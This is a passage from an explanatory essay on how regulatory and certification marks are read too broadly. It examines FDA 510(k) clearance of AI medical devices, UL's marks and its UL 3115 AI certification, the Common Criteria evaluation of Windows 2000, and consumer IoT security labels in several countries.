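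The terms also confuse specialists. Citeline's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter* reported that Exer Labs' claims exceeded the product's "510(k) clearance", although the FDA's objection was that the product had none. *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, refers to the "510(k)-cleared purpose" of software whose description matches the SeniorLife app, which was only registered. If trade journalists and lawyers describe exempt products as cleared, patients can hardly be expected to keep the terms apart. Finding out what patients and their doctors take "approved" to mean requires experiments.

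### What "FDA-cleared AI" includes

The FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised. Alshahrani counted 1,614 entries from September 1995 to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the entries were for radiology.

A company that cites the size of this list as evidence for AI in medicine is likely to mislead. Each entry is one authorisation, so a product can appear several times as new versions are authorised. Alshahrani estimated that the 1,614 entries covered 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries (399) are for imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, in which AI may be a minor component. The FDA cautions that the list is not exhaustive and depends on publicly available information.

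That limitation matters for the best-known study of how companies market these devices. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, started with about 3,500 devices that the FDA had cleared from November 2021 to March 2022. Public summaries were available for 1,100 of them, and 119 of those had significant software similar to that of devices on the FDA's list. They compared each summary with the company's marketing. They called a device "discrepant" if its web page used terms such as "AI" or "machine learning" but the summary mentioned no AI and the device was not on the FDA's list. They called it "contentious" if its marketing only hinted at AI, for example by calling the device smart.

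| Category | Devices | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing consistent with summary, AI in both | 44 | 37.0% |
| Marketing consistent with summary, AI in neither | 52 | 43.7% |
| Contentious | 8 | 6.7% |
| Discrepant | 15 | 12.6% |

If the devices with no sign of AI are excluded, the 15 discrepant devices make up a larger share, 22% of the remaining 67. The sample is small, and even if all 119 devices were drawn at random, the true share of discrepant devices in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 20%. The sample also dates from a few years ago, when there were far fewer AI clearances.

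More seriously, the FDA may have reviewed a device's AI even if the summary doesn't mention it. Companies write these summaries, and the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* only encourages them to include information that would identify AI devices. When a company advertises AI that the summary doesn't mention, there are at least three possible explanations. The company may have added an AI function after clearance, or advertised one that the product doesn't really have, and in both cases the marketing would go beyond the clearance. Or the FDA may have reviewed the function and the summary left it out, in which case the marketing is accurate. Clark and colleagues give the example of NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system whose advertisement promised "cutting-edge AI" and whose summary mentioned an algorithm without saying what kind.

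The paper itself misuses the FDA's terms. It examines whether companies had AI capabilities "appropriately approved" in their 510(k) clearance, and it concludes that the FDA had not "approved" some devices for AI. All 119 devices were cleared, and none was approved. The FDA also clears a device for an intended use, not "for AI". The paper's wording therefore overstates the devices' regulatory status, if only by habit, as do some of the companies it studies.

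### How much evidence lies behind the list

Clearance does not require evidence that patients fare better, and researchers have found very little of it. Lin and colleagues read the public decision summaries of 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023. For 323 of them (46.7%), the summary did not state the study design. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival. Only 24% gave the device's sensitivity and 22% its specificity, the two figures used in the invented X-ray certificate. A buyer who follows the advice to check the evidence behind the mark will often not find these details in the public summary. The FDA may have seen more than the companies published, so these results show only what outsiders can check.

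Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence outside the summaries as well. They took all the AI devices authorised up to 5 December 2025 from the FDA's list and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology, and removed duplicates. They then searched for evidence in three steps:

1. They ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
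2. They extracted the registration numbers of clinical trials from the FDA's summary pages.
3. They searched PubMed for papers that cited those registration numbers.

Researchers found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve devices had results posted in the trial registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed paper, and three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

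The number three depends on a definition that the researchers set in advance. They classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the result it was mainly designed to measure. Deaths, strokes, hospital admissions, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities counted as patient outcomes. Sensitivity, specificity and other measures of accuracy did not. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another substitute for patient outcomes, three measured processes such as the speed of work, and three measured patient outcomes. A large trial showing that the X-ray software finds 90% of collapsed lungs would count as measuring accuracy, because it would not show whether finding them earlier saved anyone.

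The "3 actually tested" in the title is best read as a minimum. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not access some summaries in full, that companies may hold unpublished studies, and that they did not systematically search for unregistered trials. Lin and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 39% of devices, compared with 0.9% for Abulibdeh and colleagues, who counted only papers tied to a registered trial. Much more research exists on these devices than the lower figure might suggest, but most of it is probably about accuracy. Lin and colleagues also found only three devices with patient outcomes, which gives some support to the count of three, although the two teams searched in different places and may not have found the same devices.

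Neither study had a comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may be a feature of the 510(k) route in general. A recent review, *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap persists even for a heavily studied use, AI that measures plaque in the heart's arteries on CT scans. The review did not count clearance summaries as evidence of performance. It found that the measurements help to predict heart attacks, but found no randomised trial reporting whether AI-based analysis prevents them. One such trial is recruiting patients.

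### Is clearance a proportionate test?

Defenders of the 510(k) route can accept all these figures and deny that they reveal a fault. A device of moderate risk that resembles one already in use needs less scrutiny than a pacemaker. The route lets companies improve their products in steps, and a full trial of every step would delay improvements that help patients. Such trials may be impossible for software anyway because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues concede, a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Outcome trials also make little sense for some products. In one comparison cited by Qin and colleagues, experts took an average of 25.7 minutes per patient to measure plaque by hand, while an AI system took 5.7 seconds with excellent agreement. A hospital might reasonably buy that system to save time, even without evidence that it saves lives.

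The FDA makes a stronger claim for its review. In AuntMinnie's trade report *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency said the listed devices had undergone "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including whether the studies were suitably diverse. That is hard to reconcile with the Institute of Medicine's finding that the clearance process establishes only equivalence to an earlier device. Reviewers may examine more than the law requires, particularly for AI. But nearly all the listed devices are cleared, and the FDA describes their review in words that could apply to approved devices, which comes close to overstating what clearance certifies.

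Critics reply that the "moderate risk" label depends on how a device is used. Clark and colleagues note that AI devices generally count as minor or moderate risks on the assumption that a physician reviews their suggestions. If a hospital stops checking them, the reason for the lighter review no longer holds. The predicate may also have contained no AI and never been tested in a trial, so resembling it provides little reassurance. The FDA did not ask whether the devices benefit patients, but others treat clearance as a finding of benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of outcomes, investors value start-ups by their regulatory milestones, and companies use US clearance to sell in poorer countries that lack the means to assess a device themselves.

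This last argument is persuasive about how people use clearance, but it isn't a reason for the FDA to refuse to clear the devices. Insurers could demand outcome evidence before paying, and foreign regulators could require local tests, without any change to the 510(k) process. The objection about predicates is more fundamental because it concerns the quality of the FDA's own finding, so changing how others interpret that finding would not resolve it.

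Abulibdeh and colleagues propose changing the process to require tests on representative archived data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and trials afterwards that measure outcomes in at least 2,000 patients. At the 2025 rate of 335 authorisations, the trials alone would need at least 670,000 participants a year if the requirement applied to every device, including each scanner with an AI component. Limiting it to software that acts without a doctor's review would require far fewer participants. The number of such devices is unknown because the researchers did not record how autonomous each device was.

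## Listed, recognised, classified: what UL marks cover

The best-known safety mark on toasters and power supplies in the United States comes from a private company, not from the FDA. UL Solutions, formerly Underwriters Laboratories (UL), assesses products against safety standards and lets the makers of those that pass display its mark. Marketplace's *The company that makes sure appliances don't explode* (2016) traces UL to Chicago's 1893 World's Fair, where workers caused fires by nailing electric wires into the walls. The promoters called in William Henry Merrill, an expert from a board of fire insurers, who later founded UL. Companies now put about 22 billion UL marks on products every year, but most of the people Marketplace's reporter asked in Birmingham, Alabama, had not heard of UL. They are unlikely to know that it has several marks with different meanings.

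### The marks and the permitted words

A UL Listing applies to a complete product, such as a toaster. In a guide to third-party certification, UL Solutions explains that its mark means the product complies with specified standards and that UL monitors the factory, with engineers periodically examining samples from the production line or the open market. UL tells officials who enforce building codes that the mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the product met the requirements when it left the factory. If someone modifies the product afterwards, only a field evaluation by UL can determine whether it still meets them. This limit matters little for toasters, but it matters more for a product that downloads new software every month, because each update modifies the product.

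UL can classify a product after evaluating it only for particular risks or conditions, and it then adds a "qualifying statement" to the mark itself. The mark on a fire door, for instance, might include words that limit the finding to fire resistance, so people can see that UL didn't assess the lock. Few marks have their scope printed beside them, and ISO/IEC 17030 doesn't require it. In 2013 UL introduced an "enhanced" mark, for both Listed and Classified products, that includes information about the scope of the certification.

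| Mark | What UL assessed | Where a buyer can find the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | A complete product | In the standard, which UL's online database usually identifies |
| Classified | A product, sometimes for specific risks only | In the statement beside the symbol |
| Recognized Component | A part for use inside a larger product | In the conditions that UL records in its database |
| Enhanced ("UL Certified") | A Listed or Classified product | In the mark |

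UL also tells companies how to describe their certification. *Put the UL Mark in Your Marketing* (2018), UL Solutions' advice for makers of water products, allows the maker of a Listed valve to write "our valves are UL Listed", but not "UL Classified". The company may write "UL Certified" only if the valve carries the enhanced mark. UL certifies products, not companies, so its mark may not appear on business cards, vehicles or general company advertising. A company also may not put its own untested claims close to the mark, where readers might attribute them to UL.

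"UL approved" is not among the permitted terms. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for certifying companies' AI management systems state more directly that certification "does not constitute approval, endorsement, or guarantee" of any AI system.

These rules are effective at keeping a certificate attached to the right product, but less effective at preserving its other limits. According to the 2018 advice, an advertisement that displays the mark does not need to mention the standard or any restrictions on use. A company can therefore print a Classified product's restrictions on the label and leave them out of the advertisement, which most people see first.

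### Certified parts in an uncertified whole

The Recognized Component Mark, a backward R and a U, is for parts such as power supplies, circuit boards and motors. UL calls these parts "incomplete in construction features or limited in performance capabilities", and warns that their mark is not evidence of Listing. UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification* explains that engineers evaluate each part under "conditions of acceptability", which might specify the type of housing or the highest temperature. Using the part outside those conditions can void its certification.

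Component recognition therefore means that a part is safe if the product around it meets certain conditions, which somebody still has to check. Suppose a battery pack has ten lithium-ion cells in series, none of which may exceed 4.2 volts, so the pack can safely take up to 42 volts. A charger designed for packs of 13 such cells delivers 54.6 volts. Both work safely in the products they were designed for, and UL could recognise both. If a manufacturer connects them, the charger can push each cell towards 5.46 volts and start a fire unless a protective circuit stops it. Testing each part on its own would not reveal this fault.

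A similar confusion arose with self-balancing scooters, often called hoverboards. In July 2016 companies recalled about half a million of them after almost 100 incidents of batteries catching fire or exploding. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission noted in its *Hoverboard Safety Alert* that many sellers claimed UL-compliant battery packs or chargers, which did not make the scooters compliant. UL had long certified such parts individually. When it began to certify the scooters in early 2016, under new requirements called UL 2272, it tested the whole electrical system together.

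UL 2272 solves the composition problem for fire and electric shock only. UL (2016) told buyers in a flyer that it "does NOT evaluate for performance, reliability, or rider safety". The current edition, ANSI's *Electrical Systems for Personal E-Mobility Devices* (2026), keeps the same limits and also excludes the physical hazards of using the device. Some of the excluded hazards are not the rider's fault. A scooter whose motor cuts out at full speed may throw its rider, and a genuine UL 2272 certificate gives no assurance that this won't happen.

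When UL (2016) announced the first certificate, for the Ninebot model N3M320, it reminded consumers that the certification did not address riding safety. But the first tip in its flyer was "Safety First – Make sure it is UL certified", which a hurried parent could take as covering falls. Kenneth Ross, a product safety lawyer, told Marketplace that a UL-listed product is not necessarily safe, since the rider of a certified hoverboard can still hit a wall. Marketplace attributed this to UL having tested only the battery. UL 2272 covers the entire electrical system, but collisions are a different hazard.

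### What UL 3115 asks of an AI product

UL has since extended its marks to AI. On 31 October 2025 it published UL 3115, the Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products, and three days later UL Solutions (2025) launched a certification service based on it. An outline of investigation is a set of criteria that UL writes for a technology with no established UL standard. According to UL's *Product Glossary*, stakeholders develop standards by consensus, whereas UL LLC owns the outlines and develops them outside that process. A product that meets an outline may still earn the UL Mark, so a buyer cannot tell from the mark alone whether the product met a standard or an outline.

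An outline can become a consensus standard fairly quickly. UL (2017) reports that UL 2272 made a similar move within 2016, from a document UL published itself to a national standard in the United States and Canada. UL 3115 was still an outline in July 2026. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, defends this status by arguing that UL can update an outline quickly, which is an advantage in AI. The disadvantage is that one company writes the requirements, decides who meets them and collects the fees.

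UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* groups the criteria under three headings. The technical criteria are robustness and reliability, risk management, quality management and functional safety. Functional safety means that AI performing a safety function, for example in a circuit breaker, does so correctly. The ethical criteria are fairness, bias and data privacy. The governance criteria cover data collection, documentation and management of the product over its life. Human oversight and transparency span these headings. The products covered also vary widely, from heating controls to customer-service chatbots.

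UL first agrees the product's intended use and the boundaries of the evaluation with the customer. It then looks at the user interface, including any means for a person to override the AI, and reviews the customer's quality management, risk management and evidence from design and testing. It considers cybersecurity where applicable. (UL Solutions was also to have led the US Cyber Trust Mark, a government security label for connected devices, but withdrew in late 2025.)

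UL's public descriptions list these topics but give no pass marks. The invented X-ray scheme required a sensitivity of at least 85%, so a hospital could judge whether that was enough. A buyer who knows only that UL assessed "robustness" cannot tell how often the product may fail and still pass. Some of this may be unavoidable, since one error rate could hardly suit both a heating controller and a chatbot, but it means the certificate depends more on UL's judgement than a UL 2272 certificate does.

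The contract, UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for AI safety certificates, contains two more exclusions. UL certifies the product only for AI safety, so an AI-controlled heater needs a separate assessment for electric shock. UL intends UL 3115 to be used alongside the standards for particular products, which is sensible as long as somebody carries out both assessments. The certification also does not extend to any other product, physical or digital, that incorporates the certified one.

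This second exclusion is the composition problem again. UL lists object recognition as an example use for UL 3115. Suppose UL certifies a module that takes 0.3 seconds to recognise a person, and its developer meant it for warehouse carts moving at one metre per second. A cart travels 30 centimetres before it can begin to brake. If another company installs the same module in a delivery van driving at ten metres per second, the van travels three metres before it can begin to brake. It may not brake at all if its software treats the module's answer "unsure" as "nobody there". The van is dangerous even though the module works exactly as it did when UL assessed it.

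The conditions of acceptability for a power supply can be as simple as a maximum temperature. For an AI component, they would need to cover the inputs it receives, how quickly the larger system must act and what that system does with an uncertain answer. A company that builds a van with such a component would have to know these conditions and test against them. A "Contains UL-certified AI" label on the van would be true, but pedestrians would learn very little from it about the van's safety.

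### The first two certificates

On 12 March 2026 UL Solutions (2026) announced the first certifications under UL 3115, for Omniconn Platform 4.0, which manages building systems such as cooling, and for a product from the energy company Qcells. UL first identifies the certified Qcells product as the Qcells Energy Management System, which runs energy equipment for data centres, but later explains that Qcells earned the certification for "an AI-based optimization agent" in that system. The agent forecasts electricity generation and demand, coordinates equipment on the site and advises the operators, who stay in control.

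If the certificate covers only the agent, the headline version extends it from a component to the whole product, which UL's own contract rules out. Brady (2026), in *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*, a newsletter for the business magazine Fortune, named the whole system as the certified product. Brady also described the mark's traditional promise, on tree lights and toaster cords, as "This won't kill you." That promise fits the new certificate poorly, because UL 3115 covers privacy and documentation as well as physical harm, and leaves out the electrical hazards on which the mark built its reputation.

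UL summarised the result as "confirming trustworthy performance in mission-critical environments". That suggests UL had watched the products perform in such places, but Slone said two months later that UL was delivering its AI evaluations "entirely through document review" and that "physical testing is not taking place". UL assesses documents that customers submit about how they built their systems, and it very probably did the same for the first two certificates. The contract allows UL to ask for code reviews and demonstrations, and the customer's documents may include thorough tests in working data centres. In that case, UL would have confirmed that the company's evidence met its criteria, which is useful but weaker than what the announcement suggests.

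UL has not described the service consistently in public. In the same interview, Slone said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) reports that another UL executive, Jason Chan, told a forum in Seoul in July that UL 3115 is designed to evaluate how AI systems behave in real-world operating conditions. These remarks are compatible with document review if the documents contain the results of the customer's own tests, but few people at the forum could have guessed that the customer would do the testing.

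Youngchoon Park, president of Qcells' grid and energy services business, went further in the announcement, saying the certification shows that people and AI agents working together on energy "can be safe and is ready for data center operations". A single good example is enough to show that something can be safe, but the claim of readiness extends a finding about one agent to a whole way of running data centres. Slone describes certification much more narrowly, as showing that a product met defined requirements at one point in time, "for a specific version and use case".

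UL's contract prohibits holders from creating a misleading impression of its findings. One clause bars promotional material from implying that UL is "certifying the Product". Read literally, that would forbid Park and Omniconn's chairman from mentioning a UL certification at all. Yet UL published both executives' remarks in its own announcement, and so distributed a broad reading of its findings. Issuers often have little reason to correct such readings.

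When UL announced its hoverboard service in 2016, also for a new technology that worried the public, it gave the model number and reminded consumers of a hazard it had not assessed. In 2026 it gave a version number for Omniconn's platform but none for Qcells' agent, and mentioned neither the document review nor any excluded hazard. UL does not appear to have published a scope statement for either certificate since, or to have announced any further certificates under UL 3115.

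### How much the certificate is worth

UL still has a reasonable case. Most AI products reach their buyers with no assurance except the developer's own. A UL 3115 certificate means that an outside organisation has compared the developer's evidence with published criteria, and a developer that has to hand over its risk assessments will probably write better ones. The certificate lasts three years, requires yearly surveillance, and becomes invalid if the holder doesn't tell UL about every change to the product. UL can also withdraw it if the holder misuses the mark. These conditions are stricter than those for TRUSTe's privacy seal.

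The rule on changes is strict as written and may prove hard to apply. UL Solutions has reported a significant increase in products with advanced AI capabilities, such as devices that keep learning and improving, on their own or through wireless updates. Read literally, the rule would require the maker of a product that retrains itself every night to notify UL every day. UL will have to either assess a great many small changes or agree with the maker in advance which ones matter, much as the FDA now does with its change control plans.

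Data-centre operators buying energy systems are also better placed than people buying hoverboards, because UL gives the certificate holder an assessment report and an operator can refuse to buy until it has read the report. People who work in the building or live on the same electricity grid have only the announcement and the mark. UL's practice with Classified products would suit them better. A line beside the symbol could name the agent and its version, and say that UL reviewed the maker's documents but did not test the product.

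## Security evaluations and cybersecurity labels

Computer security evaluators already publish the kind of detail that UL's AI certificates lack. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a maker states its claims in a public document, and the certificate includes a grade for how thoroughly a laboratory checked them. People still misread these certificates because the grade is easy to quote and the document can be more than a hundred pages long.

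### What an assurance level measures

The security target is a document that identifies the product and version, lists its security functions and the threats they should counter, and states the assumptions those functions depend on, such as who can enter the building. A maker may write its own requirements or adopt a protection profile, a published set of requirements for a type of product such as an operating system.

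Common Criteria security evaluations use evaluation assurance levels (EALs) from 1 to 7. According to *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), an article for IT professionals, EAL1 means that testers found the security functions to work correctly. At EAL4, evaluators also review the design and search for vulnerabilities themselves. EAL7 requires formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. Governments that recognise one another's certificates mostly do so only up to EAL4.

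The security target therefore defines the object, the property and the intended use, and a higher level means stronger evidence for the same claims. Suppose the maker of a filing program claims only that it asks for a password and records who opened each file, and assumes that all its users work on one closed office network. A laboratory could confirm these claims at EAL7, and the program might still have no defence against an attacker on the internet. A competing program that reaches only EAL2, but whose maker claims it withstands such attackers, may well be safer, although there is less evidence that it works as claimed.

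### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002 a commercial laboratory, SAIC, found that Microsoft's Windows 2000 met EAL4, plus a requirement on how Microsoft fixes flaws. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government body that oversees such evaluations, confirmed the result. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) includes a warning that no US government agency endorses or warrants the product.

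Windows 2000 also conformed to the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a set of requirements for systems that control who may use which files. The NSA derived it from a 1985 Defense Department standard and wrote it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" facing "inadvertent or casual attempts" to break in. It did not intend the profile for protection against determined, well-funded attackers. The profile assumes that administrators are competent and honest, and that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management, so an office computer that fetched a page from someone else's website was outside that assumption. NIAP allowed that users might try to get round the controls, but expected "a relatively benign environment".

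Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The claim had some basis, since the evaluation included functions such as virtual private networks and single sign-on. But a "scenario" was a way of deploying Windows, and the announcement left out the evaluation's assumptions about attackers.

| Dimension | What the evaluation covered | What Microsoft announced |
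|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Three editions with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on listed hardware | "Windows 2000 platform" |
| Property | Functions such as login, access control and audit records, but not e-mail services, the firewall or web applications | "security features of the Windows 2000 platform" |
| Intended use | A well-run network under a single management | "real-world deployment scenarios" |
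| Strength of evidence | Design documents, tests and, at EAL4, a sample of the source code | "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level" |
| Time | The configuration of October 2002 | No limit |

Microsoft did state in *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*, a guide for administrators, that the system is assured to provide effective security in the defined environment only if people install, manage and use it correctly. An administrator would have read that, but a manager who approved the purchase probably read only the announcement.

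Within days, Jonathan Shapiro, a developer of the security-focused operating system EROS, criticised the certificate on a mailing list for cryptographers. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) objected to the vocabulary as well as the assumptions. The NSA had described its profile as suitable for a "moderate level of risk". Shapiro advised reading "moderate" as "low", because the term came into use when computers were not routinely connected to the internet. Shapiro blamed "grade inflation", saying that the people behind the Common Criteria had modestly exaggerated what each level achieved because they worried that makers would think assurance impossibly difficult. When another member of the list said that businesses considered EAL4 good enough for serious use, Shapiro replied that they were wrong, since attackers routinely broke into such systems.

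Shapiro also questioned the EAL4 rating. The NSA's profile asks only for EAL3, and Shapiro could not see how an evaluation against it could properly have reached EAL4, but conceded that Microsoft's additions to the profile might explain it. They probably do, because Microsoft's security target added requirements to reach the higher level. The additions did not remove the assumption of a benign environment, however, so the more thorough evaluation Microsoft paid for still did not cover hostile networks.

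Jarvis (2004) gave the most detailed reply two years later, in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He corrected Shapiro's statement that evaluators inspect essentially none of the code. At EAL4, the evaluation manual requires them to examine a sample, and to keep sampling if what they find concerns them. Under the same manual, the vulnerability analysis shows resistance only to attackers with "low attack potential". Jarvis agreed that the profile was too weak for a computer on the internet, but asked who had claimed otherwise and hoped that Microsoft had not. Microsoft had not explicitly claimed that the profile was strong enough for the internet, but many customers in 2002 would have counted the internet among "real-world scenarios".

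Jarvis blamed buyers who compare products by level alone and never open the security target. Their behavior was partly excusable, because US policy required an evaluation for products that handled national security information, and officials who only had to meet that requirement had little reason to read further.

The standard has since changed, and the newest edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May. Every security target still includes assumptions. According to a note in the current Common Criteria, makers typically assume that administrators will always follow the rules, although some makers trust them less.

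### Labels for doorbells and baby monitors

Microsoft's security target for Windows 2000 had 121 pages, which is too long for most shoppers choosing a video doorbell. Several governments have therefore introduced small labels that shoppers can recognise at a glance. *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns* (Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb) compares the schemes in Finland, Germany and Singapore, the three that were running by May 2025. All three are voluntary and use the same European standard, ETSI EN 303 645, which has 13 provisions for consumer devices connected to the internet. The schemes differ mainly in who checks that a device meets the standard.

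In Finland, makers submit a self-assessment to the transport and communications agency, Traficom, and independent laboratories then audit the device. Since 2021 Traficom has let commercial companies do the technical inspections, but it still awards the cybersecurity label itself. According to Electronic Specifier's *The new cyber security label*, the maker must list the realistic threats to its product, and testers must assess each one. SecureWorld reports that applicants also have to explain how the device controls access, for example with passwords, and how long they will provide security support.

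Finland's cybersecurity label has modest aims. A Traficom specialist told the electronics distributor Avnet Silica that the agency wants to stop "mass attacks that come from the networks", which suggests that its main concern is not a skilled intruder targeting one household. The launch announcement, as published in Help Net Security's *Traficom's Cybersecurity label helps consumers identify devices that are sufficiently secure*, said the label "guarantees" basic information security features. Avnet Silica's article, *Cybersecurity Labeling in Finland*, omits the "basic" limit from its subtitle, "A Sure Sign of Safety".

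In Germany, the maker declares that its product meets the requirements and sends supporting evidence to the Federal Office for Information Security. The office reviews the evidence and awards the label without requiring an independent laboratory test. Both countries issue government labels, but a shopper can't tell from the label alone that a laboratory has examined the Finnish product, while the German label is based on the maker's declaration.

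Singapore's label has four levels, shown as stars. Level 1 requires only the three most basic provisions of the European standard, and the higher levels require all 13. Makers declare their own conformity at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 an independent laboratory also tests the device's binary code, the compiled form of its software, and at Level 4 a laboratory also tries to break in. Only the second star adds requirements from the standard, and the third and fourth add better evidence that the device meets them.

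| | What the device must meet | Who checks | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Criteria adapted from the European standard | Independent laboratory, then Traficom | One |
| Germany | The European standard | The maker, then a review of its papers by the federal office | One |
| Singapore | Three provisions at Level 1, all 13 above it | The maker at Levels 1 and 2, a laboratory as well at Levels 3 and 4 | Four |
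| United States (planned) | Not yet settled | Accredited laboratory, then a private administrator | One |

### One country's label in another

Singapore has mutual recognition agreements with Finland and Germany, which save makers from paying for the same assessment twice. Chiang and colleagues explain that Singapore treats a German label as equal to its own Level 2 and a Finnish label as equal to Level 3. These matches are sensible because the German label and Level 2 both depend on the maker's declaration, while the Finnish label and Level 3 both depend on an outside laboratory.

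Recognition can still widen a claim, because it means that two assessments are about equally demanding, not that they were the same. A shopper in Singapore who knows that three stars mean a test of the binary code may assume that a Finnish thermostat had that test, but the Finnish inspectors may have tested something else, depending on which threats the maker listed. The version sold in Singapore may also differ from the one tested, for instance if the maker uses another app or other servers in Asia. Singapore's two agreements also do not make a German label valid in Finland. If another country accepted everything that Singapore accepts at Level 2, a German maker's declaration would count there, although nobody in that country had examined the German scheme.

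### The US mark has no products yet

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the US Cyber Trust Mark for wireless consumer devices. Under the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the label will combine the mark with a QR code linking to a public registry with more detail. UL Solutions withdrew as the programme's lead administrator on 19 December 2025, after the FCC began a national security review of the company's alleged ties to China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program*.

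On 13 April 2026 the FCC chose the non-profit ioXt Alliance as the replacement administrator. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the FCC tells ioXt not to claim or imply that its selection is government approval of anything beyond its part in the programme. This addresses scope creep by the administrator before any device has a label.

No product carries the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark as of early December 2026. The companies that will award it had only conditional approval in August and could not yet authorise its use, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026). At the end of October, the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the FCC had still not settled the security controls or the methods for testing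 them. The FCC now expects labelled products in shops by late 2027, according to Collins (2026) in *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, an interview with Grace Burkard, ioXt's director of operations.

Burkard concedes that the mark "cannot be a 100% guarantee of security", because new vulnerabilities emerge constantly. But he also says that the laboratories will test the app and cloud services as well as the device, so that the programme "covers the whole thing". The FCC's definition is narrower because it excludes third-party components that the manufacturer does not control. If a doorbell works with another company's voice assistant, the label may not cover the assistant. Nextgov/FCW went further than Burkard, describing a label that deems devices "cybersecure".

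Makers have a strong reason not to overstate what the mark means. The FCC decided against a "safe harbor" rule protecting participants from lawsuits, so a company whose labelled camera is hacked could still be sued over what it told customers.

### Why time is the hardest dimension

Most scope creep starts with a change, such as selling a new version under an old certificate or putting a product to a new use. But a security label can lose its value even when the product and its use stay the same. If a researcher finds a flaw that was there from the beginning, or the maker stops issuing updates, the device becomes easier to attack while keeping the same label.

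The Windows 2000 certificate applied to Service Pack 3 with one further fix. A customer who installed the next security fix no longer had the exact configuration that the evaluators had examined, and a customer who didn't install it kept a known vulnerability. The additional requirement on fixing flaws partly addressed this. *Windows and Common Criteria* interprets it to mean that Microsoft would not need a new evaluation for every fix. That helped only while Microsoft issued fixes, and it planned to support Windows 2000 only until mid-2010.

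For consumer labels, the main tools are an expiry date and a stated support period, and the two need to agree. Suppose a camera receives a three-year label on 1 March 2028, and its maker promises security updates until 1 March 2030. On 1 June 2030, someone discovers a flaw that lets strangers watch through the camera. The maker has no obligation to fix it, but the label remains valid for another nine months. A five-year label would remain valid for another 33 months.

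The FCC is deciding whether products with the Cyber Trust Mark must renew their certification every three years or every five. A committee of stakeholders recommended five years, because a shorter period would burden manufacturers. The FCC's staff prefer three, because they fear threats change too fast for a five-year label. Either way, manufacturers would have to meet any requirements added since the previous certification, as *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports. The FCC may also order more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children. It is taking comments until 23 December.

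Renewal every three years would not close the gap in the camera example. The label would have to expire on the renewal date or at the end of support, whichever came first. Even then, the mark would stay on boxes in warehouses and on cameras that people had already bought. Unlike a printed certificate, the registry behind the QR code can change after the sale, and the FCC plans to use it to show how long the maker promises support. But this helps only if people scan the code again years later, and Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people were reluctant to scan such codes even once.

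A label can avoid part of the problem by certifying that the maker will fix security holes until a set date, such as March 2030. That claim can stay true as new holes are found, provided that someone checks that the maker does so, whereas "no known holes" may be false within a week. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists surveillance after sale among the FCC's questions, alongside renewal and complaints. The questions about surveillance may therefore matter more than how long the certificate lasts.

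Tests of AI models face the same difficulty. Someone can publish a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards the day after a laboratory tests them, even though the model has not changed.

### One label or several levels

Burkard defends the single American label as easy to recognise and understand, because a product either has it or does not. A single label also leaves no low grade that a seller can present as an achievement. Singapore's scheme, by contrast, lets a maker display a one-star government label after declaring conformity with three provisions.

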